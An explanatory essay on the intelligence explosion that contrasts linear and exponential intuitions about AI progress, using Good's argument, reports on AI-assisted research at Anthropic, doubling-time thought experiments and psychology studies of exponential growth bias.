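# The intelligence explosion and the difference between linear and exponential intuitions about progress

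## What an intelligence explosion is and how its speed is described

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Better systems do that work better, so each advance helps produce the next. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (R&D means research and development), a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, describes it as years of AI progress happening in months or less. The paper's authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No one has yet observed a complete intelligence explosion. People who study the idea disagree about whether one will happen, and those who expect one disagree about whether it would take days or years.

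### Good's argument

The classic case for an intelligence explosion is short. The statistician I. J. Good (1965, often dated 1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of some fifty pages on meaning, memory and the brain, because he thought that designing such a machine would take a better understanding of human thought. He also thought that humanity's survival depended on building one soon. His argument for the explosion itself takes two sentences. Step by step, it goes like this:

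1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does. People designed it, and it is a better designer than they are, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That successor is ultraintelligent too, so step 3 applies to the successor, then to the successor's successor, and so on.

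Good did not state the fourth step and went straight from the third to the conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The steps establish a loop but not its speed, because they don't specify how much better each machine is than its maker or how long each machine takes to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the improvement keeps halving. Every machine is better than its maker, as the argument requires, but none is ever 22% better than the first.

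Suppose instead that every machine is 10% better than its maker. Capability then doubles in a little over seven generations. If a generation takes ten years, doubling takes about 73 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. If a generation takes a week, doubling takes less than two months. Good's premises are true in all of these cases.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the claims about growth. Many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off, so someone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that growth will be fast and that it will stay fast while intelligence rises many times over. Thorstad concludes that nobody has shown this. One can reject his conclusion and still accept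 that a claim about speed needs its own evidence.

### The loop as it runs today

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for Good's loop, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next. A company trains a model by using large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished model then helps the company's staff build a separate successor. The word "self" is therefore a little misleading, because the loop does not depend on a model rewriting itself while it runs.

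In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave an inside account of that help in *When AI builds itself*. The account divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea to try.

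Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adopts, and it can work on poorly specified problems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals are worth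 pursuing.

In rough outline, each cycle of the loop starts with staff choosing a direction. The current model writes the code, runs many of the experiments and reports the results. Staff then decide which changes to keep, and the company uses them to train a new model, which replaces the current one as the assistant.

That is a company's description of its own product, but an outside assessment is broadly consistent with it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the basis for the assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people still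 controlled the process and AI acted largely as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. By Anthropic's own count, which GovAI cites, AI did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision.

This loop could reinforce itself because a better model is a better assistant and because a company can run many copies of it at once. GovAI points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. In Rodriguez's account, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a company hands a large share of the coding and experiments to a model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.

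Writers use that term in different ways. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says it has not reached that point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that helps to speed up AI research, which is already happening. The wider sense is more useful here because the development loop can speed up long before people stop taking part in it. The narrower case can be called "fully autonomous". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI models cannot yet build their successors without people but could become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

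Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Debates about "fast" or "slow" take-off are about how long this period would last, though people draw the line between the two in different places.

### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of capability is how good AI systems are at a given moment. The rate of progress is how much the level rises in a month or a year. Progress accelerates when that rate goes up. These three quantities are like a car's position, speed and acceleration.

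Putting a number on a level takes a measure, and two of them come up again and again in this subject:

- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.
- A capabilities index is a single score per model that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests; the research group Epoch AI publishes one (the ECI), and Anthropic has its own version (the AECI).

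Neither measure is perfect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a doubled rate with an imaginary index that gains 15 points a year and then 30. The table below shows that index over four years, assuming a starting score of 100.

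| Year | Score at the end of the year (level) | Points gained in the year (rate) | Change in the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15 | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | 30 | +15 |
| 4 | 190 | 30 | 0 |

In year 3 the rate of progress doubles, but the level rises by only 23%. In year 4 progress is still twice as fast as in year 2, but it is no longer speeding up. The headline "AI progress has doubled" would be true in both years. For an intelligence explosion, the yearly gain would have to keep rising, for example to 60 points in year 4 and 120 in year 5.

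METR's main result about Anthropic, as The Indian Express quotes it, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. This does not mean the models are 1.9 times as capable, and it does not by itself imply that the rate will double again.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to precautions as its models grow more powerful. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is based on the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must run at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of that research must be a plausible cause. A very capable model would not meet this threshold if progress towards it had been steady.

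Amodei's latest proposal also targets speed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve future ones, and that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The delay lengthens the generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes) but doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in each period, and exponential when it rises by the same percentage. If two quantities start at 100 and one gains 10 a year while the other gains 10% a year, both stand at 110 after one year. After two years they stand at 120 and 121, a difference probably too small to detect in practice. After ten years they stand at 200 and 259, and after fifty at 600 and about 11,700.

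The doubling time is the time that a quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth it stays constant: at 10% a year it is about 7.3 years, whether the quantity is going from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. Under linear growth it gets longer and longer. The quantity that gains 10 a year needs ten years for its first doubling, twenty for its second and forty for its third. In symbols, if A₀ is the starting value, t the time that has passed, b the fixed gain per period and T the doubling time, then:

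- linear growth: A(t) = A₀ + b·t
- exponential growth: A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/T)

Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years. Both grow exponentially, but their doubling times differ.

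The word "accelerating" can also mislead. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year's gain is larger than the last, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that "growth rate" usually means a percentage, and that most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind something faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage keeps rising and doubling times shrink.

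A change in doubling time can make a large difference within two years. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can reliably complete, used to double about every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three in one year and about 11 in two, compared with 8 and 64 with a four-month doubling time.

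Few people would have guessed 64 from being told "every four months instead of every seven". So to understand an intelligence explosion, we need to know what our intuitions get wrong when growth compounds, and what in the loop that Good described would make a take-off fast or slow.

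## A system that doubles every hour

Suppose an AI system starts at about one-millionth of human level and its capability doubles every hour. Twenty doublings multiply its capability by 2^20, or about a million, so the system reaches human level at hour 20. Ten more doublings multiply it by 1,024, so at hour 30 the system is at about a thousand times human level.

At hour 10 the system is at only about 0.1% of human level. An observer who measures it every hour but doesn't know it is doubling would see that it rose from about 0.05% to about 0.1% in the last hour. If she assumes it will keep gaining the same amount every hour, she will expect it to reach human level in another 2,046 hours, or about 85 days. It will actually get there in 10 hours, because the amount it gains also doubles every hour.

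At hour 17 the system stands at one-eighth of human level, up from one-sixteenth an hour before. The same observer now expects to wait 14 more hours. It takes 3. Here are her forecasts at some other times:

| Hour | Level (human level = 100%) | Her forecast of the time left | Actual time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 120 years | 19 hours |
| 5 | 0.003% | 7.5 years | 15 hours |
| 10 | 0.1% | 85 days | 10 hours |
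| 15 | 3% | 62 hours | 5 hours |
| 17 | 12.5% | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| 19 | 50% | 2 hours | 1 hour |

When n doublings remain, the system stands at 1/2ⁿ of human level, and it gained half of that in the last hour. Dividing the distance still to go by the last hour's gain gives her forecast:

(1 − 1/2ⁿ) ÷ (1/2ⁿ⁺¹) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 hours

The right answer is n hours. Her forecasts are therefore worst at the beginning, when a good forecast would be most useful.

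She could catch the mistake without knowing anything about AI. Between hour 10 and hour 11, her estimate of the time left drops from 85 days to 43, although only an hour has passed. If she divided each reading by the previous one instead of subtracting it, she would get 2 every time, and she could count the doublings that remain. In experiments, psychologists have measured a tendency to underestimate compounding growth, which they call exponential growth bias.

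Straight-line projection fails above human level too. At hour 20, when the system reaches human level, it has gained half of that level in the last hour. The observer therefore expects it to reach six times human level by hour 30, but it reaches 1,024 times. The system goes from a tenth of human level to ten times human level in less than seven hours, so someone who waits until it looks roughly human before paying attention has little time to respond.

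### The chessboard, the pond, the bottle and the lake

People have explained doubling with stories like this for a long time, and the older ones bring out different things.

Someone puts one grain on the first square of the chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and keeps doubling up to the sixty-fourth. In a 2013 blog post for Mother Jones, the journalist Kevin Drum credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with an analogy about the "back half of the chessboard", where growth that looked insignificant for a long time suddenly explodes. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains in total. The thirty-third holds one grain more than all of them combined, and every later square likewise holds more than all the squares before it.

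*Albert Bartlett and Implications of Exponential Growth*, a conference abstract about the physicist's work, gives his rule that when consumption of a resource doubles at a steady pace, people use about as much in each doubling period as in all of earlier history. The same rule applies to AI chips, whose output doubles roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If output had always doubled every year, each year's output would about equal that of all previous years combined.

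In one riddle, duckweed doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30, and the solver has to say when it covered half. The answer is day 29, which one finds by counting back from the end, without knowing how much duckweed there was at the start. The same method works for a system that doubles every hour. It is at 50% of human level one hour before reaching it and at about 3% five hours before, whether it started at a millionth or a billionth of that level. The riddle also shows the risk of waiting, since a gardener who plans to act when the pond is half covered will have one day left.

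Bartlett illustrates exponential growth with bacteria in a bottle, whose size sets a limit that he later moves. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, one bacterium goes into the bottle at 11:00, the number of bacteria doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is still 97% empty, and Bartlett asks whether an average bacterium would see a problem. He had a real case in mind. Someone had written to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that population growth was no concern because the valley had 15 times as much open land as developed land. The bottle has the same ratio of empty to filled space at 11:56. Bartlett made the illustration famous in the talk on which the paper is based, *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, which began with the claim that our inability to understand the exponential function is the "greatest shortcoming of the human race". He first made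 that claim in September 1969 and went on giving the talk about once every eight and a half days for 36 years.

Bartlett then supposes that some farsighted bacteria look for space and find three more bottles at 11:59. They now have four times as much room, which lasts them until 12:02 because each doubling of the space adds one minute.

Nobody knows exactly where human level lies, but as long as the hourly doubling continues, even a very large error about it makes only a small difference to when the system gets there. If human level were four times higher than we thought, the system would reach it at hour 22 instead of hour 20. If it were a thousand times higher, the system would reach it at about hour 30.

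Kevin Drum's lake example is the version closest to AI. It appeared in Mother Jones in 2013, and a forum post, *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, quotes it at length. In 1940, Lake Michigan is empty and you add one fluid ounce of water. Eighteen months later you add two ounces, and the amount keeps doubling every eighteen months. By 1970 you have added 16,000 gallons, about enough for a suburban swimming pool. By 2010 there are a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the water is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

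According to Marketplace (2013), Drum chose Lake Michigan because he took the human brain to perform about 10 quadrillion calculations per second and thought that the same number of fluid ounces would fill the lake. The lake's roughly 4,900 cubic kilometres of water come to about 17 times as many ounces, but that difference is only about four doublings, or six years on Drum's schedule.

The lake analogy therefore includes dates and represents something engineers can measure. Drum also used it to answer people who asked for examples of AI in 2013 and weren't impressed by driverless cars or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. In his blog post, he replied that we should expect unimpressive examples on the way to AI, and that they show how close it is.

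I. J. Good's loop may well produce a curve like that, but Drum's reply proves less than he claimed. A lake bed with a few inches of water looks the same whether the next delivery will be twice as large or the deliveries are about to stop. Weak AI results are likewise compatible with an explosion that is near, far off or never going to happen. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the doublings. Drum had one for computing power, but not for what AI systems could do.

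That gap became harder to overlook as 2025 approached. In Mother Jones (2017), Drum wrote that computers with roughly the raw processing power of a brain already existed, but that they cost more than $100 million each and their internal design might or might not suit the job. He now expected full human-level AI around 2045. In a short forum comment written after 2025 had passed, Prashant Kotak assumed the lake was full and continued the doubling, which gives enough water for two lakes after 18 months and four after another 18. The arithmetic is fair, but it concerns calculations per second, and a machine that matches a brain in those doesn't automatically have a person's abilities.

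### What has to be true for the example to work

The hourly example assumes that a doubling takes an hour, that the doubling time stays constant, that "twice as capable" has a real meaning, and that the system reaches no ceiling along the way.

A constant doubling time is a demanding condition, because the speed of improvement must stay proportional to the capability already reached. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes exponential growth as dA/dt = kA, where A is capability, t is time and k is a constant. At hour 20, the system must gain capability about a thousand times as fast as at hour 10. That could happen if a better system is a better researcher, but being a better researcher doesn't guarantee it.

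The blog post *Takeoff Speed* shows this with a small model. A system does research at a speed proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on how much research has accumulated. If doubling the accumulated research doubles the system's intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If doubling its intelligence instead takes four times as much accumulated research, its intelligence grows linearly, because the extra speed only just makes up for the harder problems.

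The post's author concluded that growth would be exponential only if research were one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns. Commenters replied that a breakthrough may well improve a system by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount, and the author agreed that this made exponential growth more plausible. The doubling time could also shrink. *Takeoff Speed* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in which each breakthrough makes an AI 10% faster. The AI goes from one breakthrough every nine days in early January to one every second by late March.

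"Twice as capable" needs a scale. One can count grains and bacteria and measure water in ounces, but capability has no obvious unit. A system at half of human level might do half of the tasks that people do, or all of them at half the speed, or all of them with twice as many mistakes. The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve.

Ord points out that exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later reaches a limit and flattens out, so the whole curve looks like a stretched S. The standard equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the limit. The second term is tiny compared with the first while A is far below K, and cancels it when A reaches K.

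If the system in the hourly example had a ceiling at twice human level, it would be only 0.05% behind pure doubling at hour 10, too little for an observer to notice. It would reach human level at hour 21, one hour late, and at hour 30 it would be just under twice human level instead of a thousand times. With a ceiling at half of human level, the first ten hours would look almost the same, but the system would never reach human level. Ten hours of perfect doubling are therefore good evidence about hour 11 but rather poor evidence about hour 30.

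The one-hour doubling time is the least realistic number in the example. Ord stresses the importance of generation time. If each new system is 10% better than the one that built it, capability can double in an hour only if each generation takes about eight minutes. Anthropic's 14-day delay between models is more than ten times as long as the whole thirty-hour example.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast take-off as one in which capabilities rise dramatically over days or even hours. According to 80,000 Hours, people initially discussed whether an intelligence explosion could happen overnight, but few now find that plausible because experiments and training runs take time. 80,000 Hours suggests a timescale of months.

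### Doubling every four months, or every seventy years

Anthropic reports that AI time horizons now double roughly every four months. At that rate, the same system would take 80 months, or 6.7 years, to double twenty times, and ten years to double thirty times.

The observer, who now measures the system every four months, makes the same mistake. After three years and four months, when the system is at 0.1% of human level, she expects to wait another 682 years, but it takes another three years and four months. When it is at one-eighth, she expects to wait four years and eight months, but it takes one year. Her forecasts are too long by the same factors as before, because those factors depend only on the number of doublings that remain. The curve has the same shape because growth still compounds, but the longer doubling time makes the change less sudden. The hourly system goes from one-eighth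 of human level to eight times human level in six hours. The four-month system takes two years, which is still very fast by the standards of most institutions, but people would have time to notice and respond.

Exponential growth can be slow, as Drum's 2017 article illustrates. He wrote that robots would go from a thousandth of human brainpower to full human intelligence in "the final few doublings", in a relative blink of an eye. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. He also wrote that computing power doubles every couple of years, so the increase would take about twenty years.

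The computer scientist Ed Felten took the point about speed to its limit around the start of 2018, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP). A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, he wrote, and yet he will never experience a "wealth explosion" that makes him unimaginably rich. At 1% a year, money doubles about every 70 years, as the last row of this table shows:

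| Doubling time | Time from a millionth to the full level | Time left at 0.1% | Straight-line forecast at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 10 hours | 85 days |
| 4 months | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 682 years |
| 2 years | 40 years | 20 years | 4,092 years |
| 70 years (1% a year) | about 1,400 years | about 700 years | about 143,000 years |

A saver who projected last year's interest in a straight line would eventually be wrong by a huge margin, but not within their lifetime. Felten is right that exponential growth can be slow, but the savings account doesn't show that AI's doubling time is long. It also doesn't address faster kinds of growth, which Felten set aside because nothing can literally become infinite. But Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

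Felten's second argument applies even when the doubling is quick. Computing power doubled every 18 months for decades and improved about ten-billion-fold. He thought this was a big deal but had not fundamentally changed human life, because each doubling did less for the things people care about, such as health. He found a clearer example in chess programs, whose ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while the computers and algorithms behind them improved exponentially.

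Felten argued that if designing better machines is like playing chess, a machine's design skill rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows in proportion to T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. He found this very plausible but did not claim to know it. Chess ratings are also only one of several ways to measure playing strength.

Drum and Felten looked at the same decades of doubling computing power, and both thought its effect on daily life had been modest so far. Drum expected most of the effect to arrive in the last few doublings before computers matched the brain, much as most of the lake's water arrives in the last few doublings before it is full. Felten expected each doubling to bring less than the one before. Both expectations are consistent with the effects of computing power up to then.

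## How people misjudge compounding growth, and whether AI forecasters do

The observer in the hourly example made a mistake that psychologists have studied for about fifty years. In a typical experiment, they show people a growing quantity, or say how fast it grows, and ask them to estimate a later value without a calculator. Most people answer far too low, an error called exponential growth bias. Some writers believe this bias explains why so many people expect too little of AI. The experiments alone can't show whether that is true, because an experimenter knows which curve the quantity follows, while a forecaster has to work it out.

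### The experiments

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known study, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in 1975. In one task, participants saw an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1970 to 1974, and had to estimate its 1979 value intuitively. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Adding 93 points a year, the gain from 1973 to 1974, gives only about 610. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the right answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

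The participants may have let the growth compound, rather than drawing a straight line, but at far too low a rate. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that a simple formula fitted the answers in the 1975 study. If a series multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is usually below 0.2. For the index above, b = 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue it as though it grew by 22% a year instead of 172%. She would expect about 400 in 1979, even lower than the straight-line answer.

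Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did no better when they saw more points of the series. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when the series was inverted, so that the quantity shrank instead of growing. Progress in computing, for instance, can be described as more calculations per dollar or as a lower cost per calculation, and their result suggests that the falling cost would be easier to project. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers met the statistical standard.

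In three further experiments, published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers showed people pictures of duckweed spreading over a pond and asked them to predict how long it would take to cover the surface. The participants still underestimated the growth.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a reminder that experienced researchers can underestimate exponential growth too. He also complains that other researchers kept citing it for decades without checking it. But later researchers found the same bias with other participants and tasks, so the case for it no longer depends on the 1975 study.

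Some of the later evidence comes from household finance. A person who ignores compounding would expect $10,000 in savings at 7% interest to grow to $38,000 in forty years, when it would grow to about $150,000. This underestimate gives her less reason to save. She will also tend to underestimate what a loan costs.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for this pattern in surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers asked people to estimate the total repayment on a $1,000 purchase paid off in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. For a total of $1,200, the true rate is about 35% a year. The obvious answer, 20%, is too low because the borrower repays monthly and owes the full $1,000 only at the start.

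Households with a stronger bias borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) adds that these households owned fewer stocks and had less wealth, but did not have more long-term debt relative to their income. Stango and Zinman's model had predicted all of this, including the result on long-term debt. These are only correlations, and people who are bad at interest calculations may differ from others in ways the surveys missed.

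The coronavirus pandemic let psychologists study how people judge a real case of exponential growth that the public was following. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report three online studies with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

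These participants were describing the past week, so people can get a trend wrong even before they extrapolate it. The error was also not just a matter of arithmetic, since it was stronger among conservatives than liberals. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. For the first three days, conservatives' figures were even further above the truth than liberals' figures, so conservatives were not simply guessing low.

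### Ways to reduce the error

The most useful study of remedies is *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020). Schonger and Sele told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. They randomly assigned each student one of four versions of the problem. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Within each group, some had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. All were asked not to use a calculator.

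| Growth as the students read it | Question | Right answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

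Growth is easier to calculate from a doubling time than from a daily percentage. With a doubling time of three days, a student can find the total after thirty days by doubling 974 ten times, instead of multiplying it by 1.26 thirty times. Dividing 72 by the percentage gives a rough doubling time, which is 2.8 days for growth of 26% a day and 8 days for 9%.

Changing the question made an even bigger difference than changing the units. When students had to name a number of days, the median answer was right in both versions. Most AI forecasts also answer a "when" question, but forecasters may not do as well as the students, who knew how fast the disease was spreading. The hourly observer also asked how long she would have to wait, and she went wrong because she didn't know the system was doubling.

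Schonger and Sele also asked students about the benefit of hand-washing and social distancing that cut the growth rate from 26% a day to 9%. After 30 days the country would have about 13,000 cases instead of a million, so the measures would prevent about 986,000. Among students who were given growth rates as percentages, the median estimate was 8,600 cases prevented. Among those given doubling times, it was 82,000, still less than a tenth of the correct number. But students did well when asked how many days the measures would delay reaching a million cases. The correct answer was 50, and the median estimates were 60 with percentages and 50 with doubling times.

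People may therefore undervalue attempts to slow any compounding process if they think about the level it will reach. These attempts include proposals to lengthen the time between generations of AI systems, such as Amodei's waiting period between models. Based on the experiment, people may better appreciate the benefit of such a delay if it is described as time gained.

Knowing about the bias did not keep most students from showing it. Among those asked for a number of cases, 83% of those who read percentages and 91% of those who read doubling times thought other people's answers were too low, but most of them had already given answers that were too low themselves. People also tend to trust their own answers more than they should. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that how much people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do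 with how much it would help them. In the earlier research that Lammers and colleagues review, people who consistently used straight-line reasoning were especially confident in their forecasts.

A warning can help if it contains the right numbers. In the second study by Lammers and colleagues, half of the participants read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their view of how cases had grown over the previous week. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number on four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who predicted only the final number.

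A doubling time is most useful to someone who counts the doublings, a habit Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. If cases have just gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 is only three more doublings away, though it still looks far off.

In both studies, people who received the help also supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German research note, likewise argues that a small educational prompt can reduce the bias and increase support for such measures. Elsewhere, lessons about compounding have partly reduced the bias in some studies and had almost no effect in others, according to Schonger and Sele. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the virus was in the news and mattered to everyone.

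Logarithmic charts help as well. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, instead of adding the same amount as on an ordinary chart, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, asked 122 participants to predict the course of epidemics from 20 charts each. Participants badly underestimated growth when they saw ordinary charts, most of all when the epidemic was already advanced, but their predictions were nearly correct with logarithmic charts.

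Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias but underestimated exponential ones. This probably explains why a logarithmic scale helps, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line. People made smaller errors if they knew more mathematics or saw data without random scatter. Measurements of AI progress have plenty of scatter, so forecasters don't have the advantage of clean data.

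The bias in these experiments arises when people judge growth quickly and without aids. Professional forecasters have calculators, logarithmic charts and days to think. A spreadsheet can do the multiplication for them, but they still have to decide what growth rate to use and how long the growth will last.

### Kurzweil's and Schrittwieser's claims about AI

Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He used the term "intuitive linear" view for the assumption that progress will continue at its current rate. He thought most long-range forecasters made this assumption, although history shows that the rate keeps rising. He gave two reasons for the mistake. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, and people judge the pace of change mostly by the last few years.

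Kurzweil's example was a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubles every decade, so he expected a century's worth of progress in 25 years.

Kurzweil's figure of 25 years seems to come from giving each decade the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second brings 40, and half of the third brings another 40. If the rate rises smoothly, a century's worth takes about 30 years. The same correction reduces his more famous estimate, that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, to about 15,000. If the rate of progress really doubles every decade, his criticism of the laureate is fair, because these corrections are small compared with the difference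 between 30 years and 100.

Kurzweil had good data on one quantity, the computing speed that $1,000 buys, but nobody has a comparable record for "progress" as a whole. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion of his later book, includes the complaint that he leaves out many technologies that have broken his law, and the reply that this complaint isn't much use without specific examples.

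Kurzweil also wrote that people expect too much in the short term, because they forget the details that cause delays, and too little in the long term. That may well be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a forecast that comes true late can be counted as a short-term error and one that comes true early as a result of the linear view.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a more testable case in his essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", published on 27 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. The "again" refers to the pandemic, when, Schrittwieser recalled, politicians and journalists kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility after the trend had made it obvious. He thought people who said AI progress had stalled, or that AI was a bubble, were repeating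 the mistake. They talked to a new model, noticed little difference from the last one and concluded that not much was happening, while the length of the tasks models could complete kept doubling.

FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox writes that policymakers with time to follow only one indicator should arguably choose METR's chart of time horizons, which he reads as showing exponential growth.

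But someone who says that AI has stalled doesn't necessarily have the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured. Their participants accepted the series of numbers they were given but extrapolated it poorly, whereas someone who calls AI a bubble rejects the data on AI progress, doubts that they measure anything important, or thinks the trend is about to end. She may be wrong about all of this and still understand exponential growth, so practice with doubling times would not change her mind, though a better measurement might.

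### How the forecasts have turned out

Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Understanding AI reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. By that measure, his forecast came true several months early.

The same source allows a small test of linear and exponential extrapolation. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, could do tasks that take a person 40 minutes, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, could do three-hour tasks. A straight line through those two points gives about 4.8 hours in February 2026, and an exponential curve gives about 9.3. The estimate of 12 hours was higher than both, but much closer to the exponential. This test uses one measure over little more than a year, and choosing other models will give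 different numbers.

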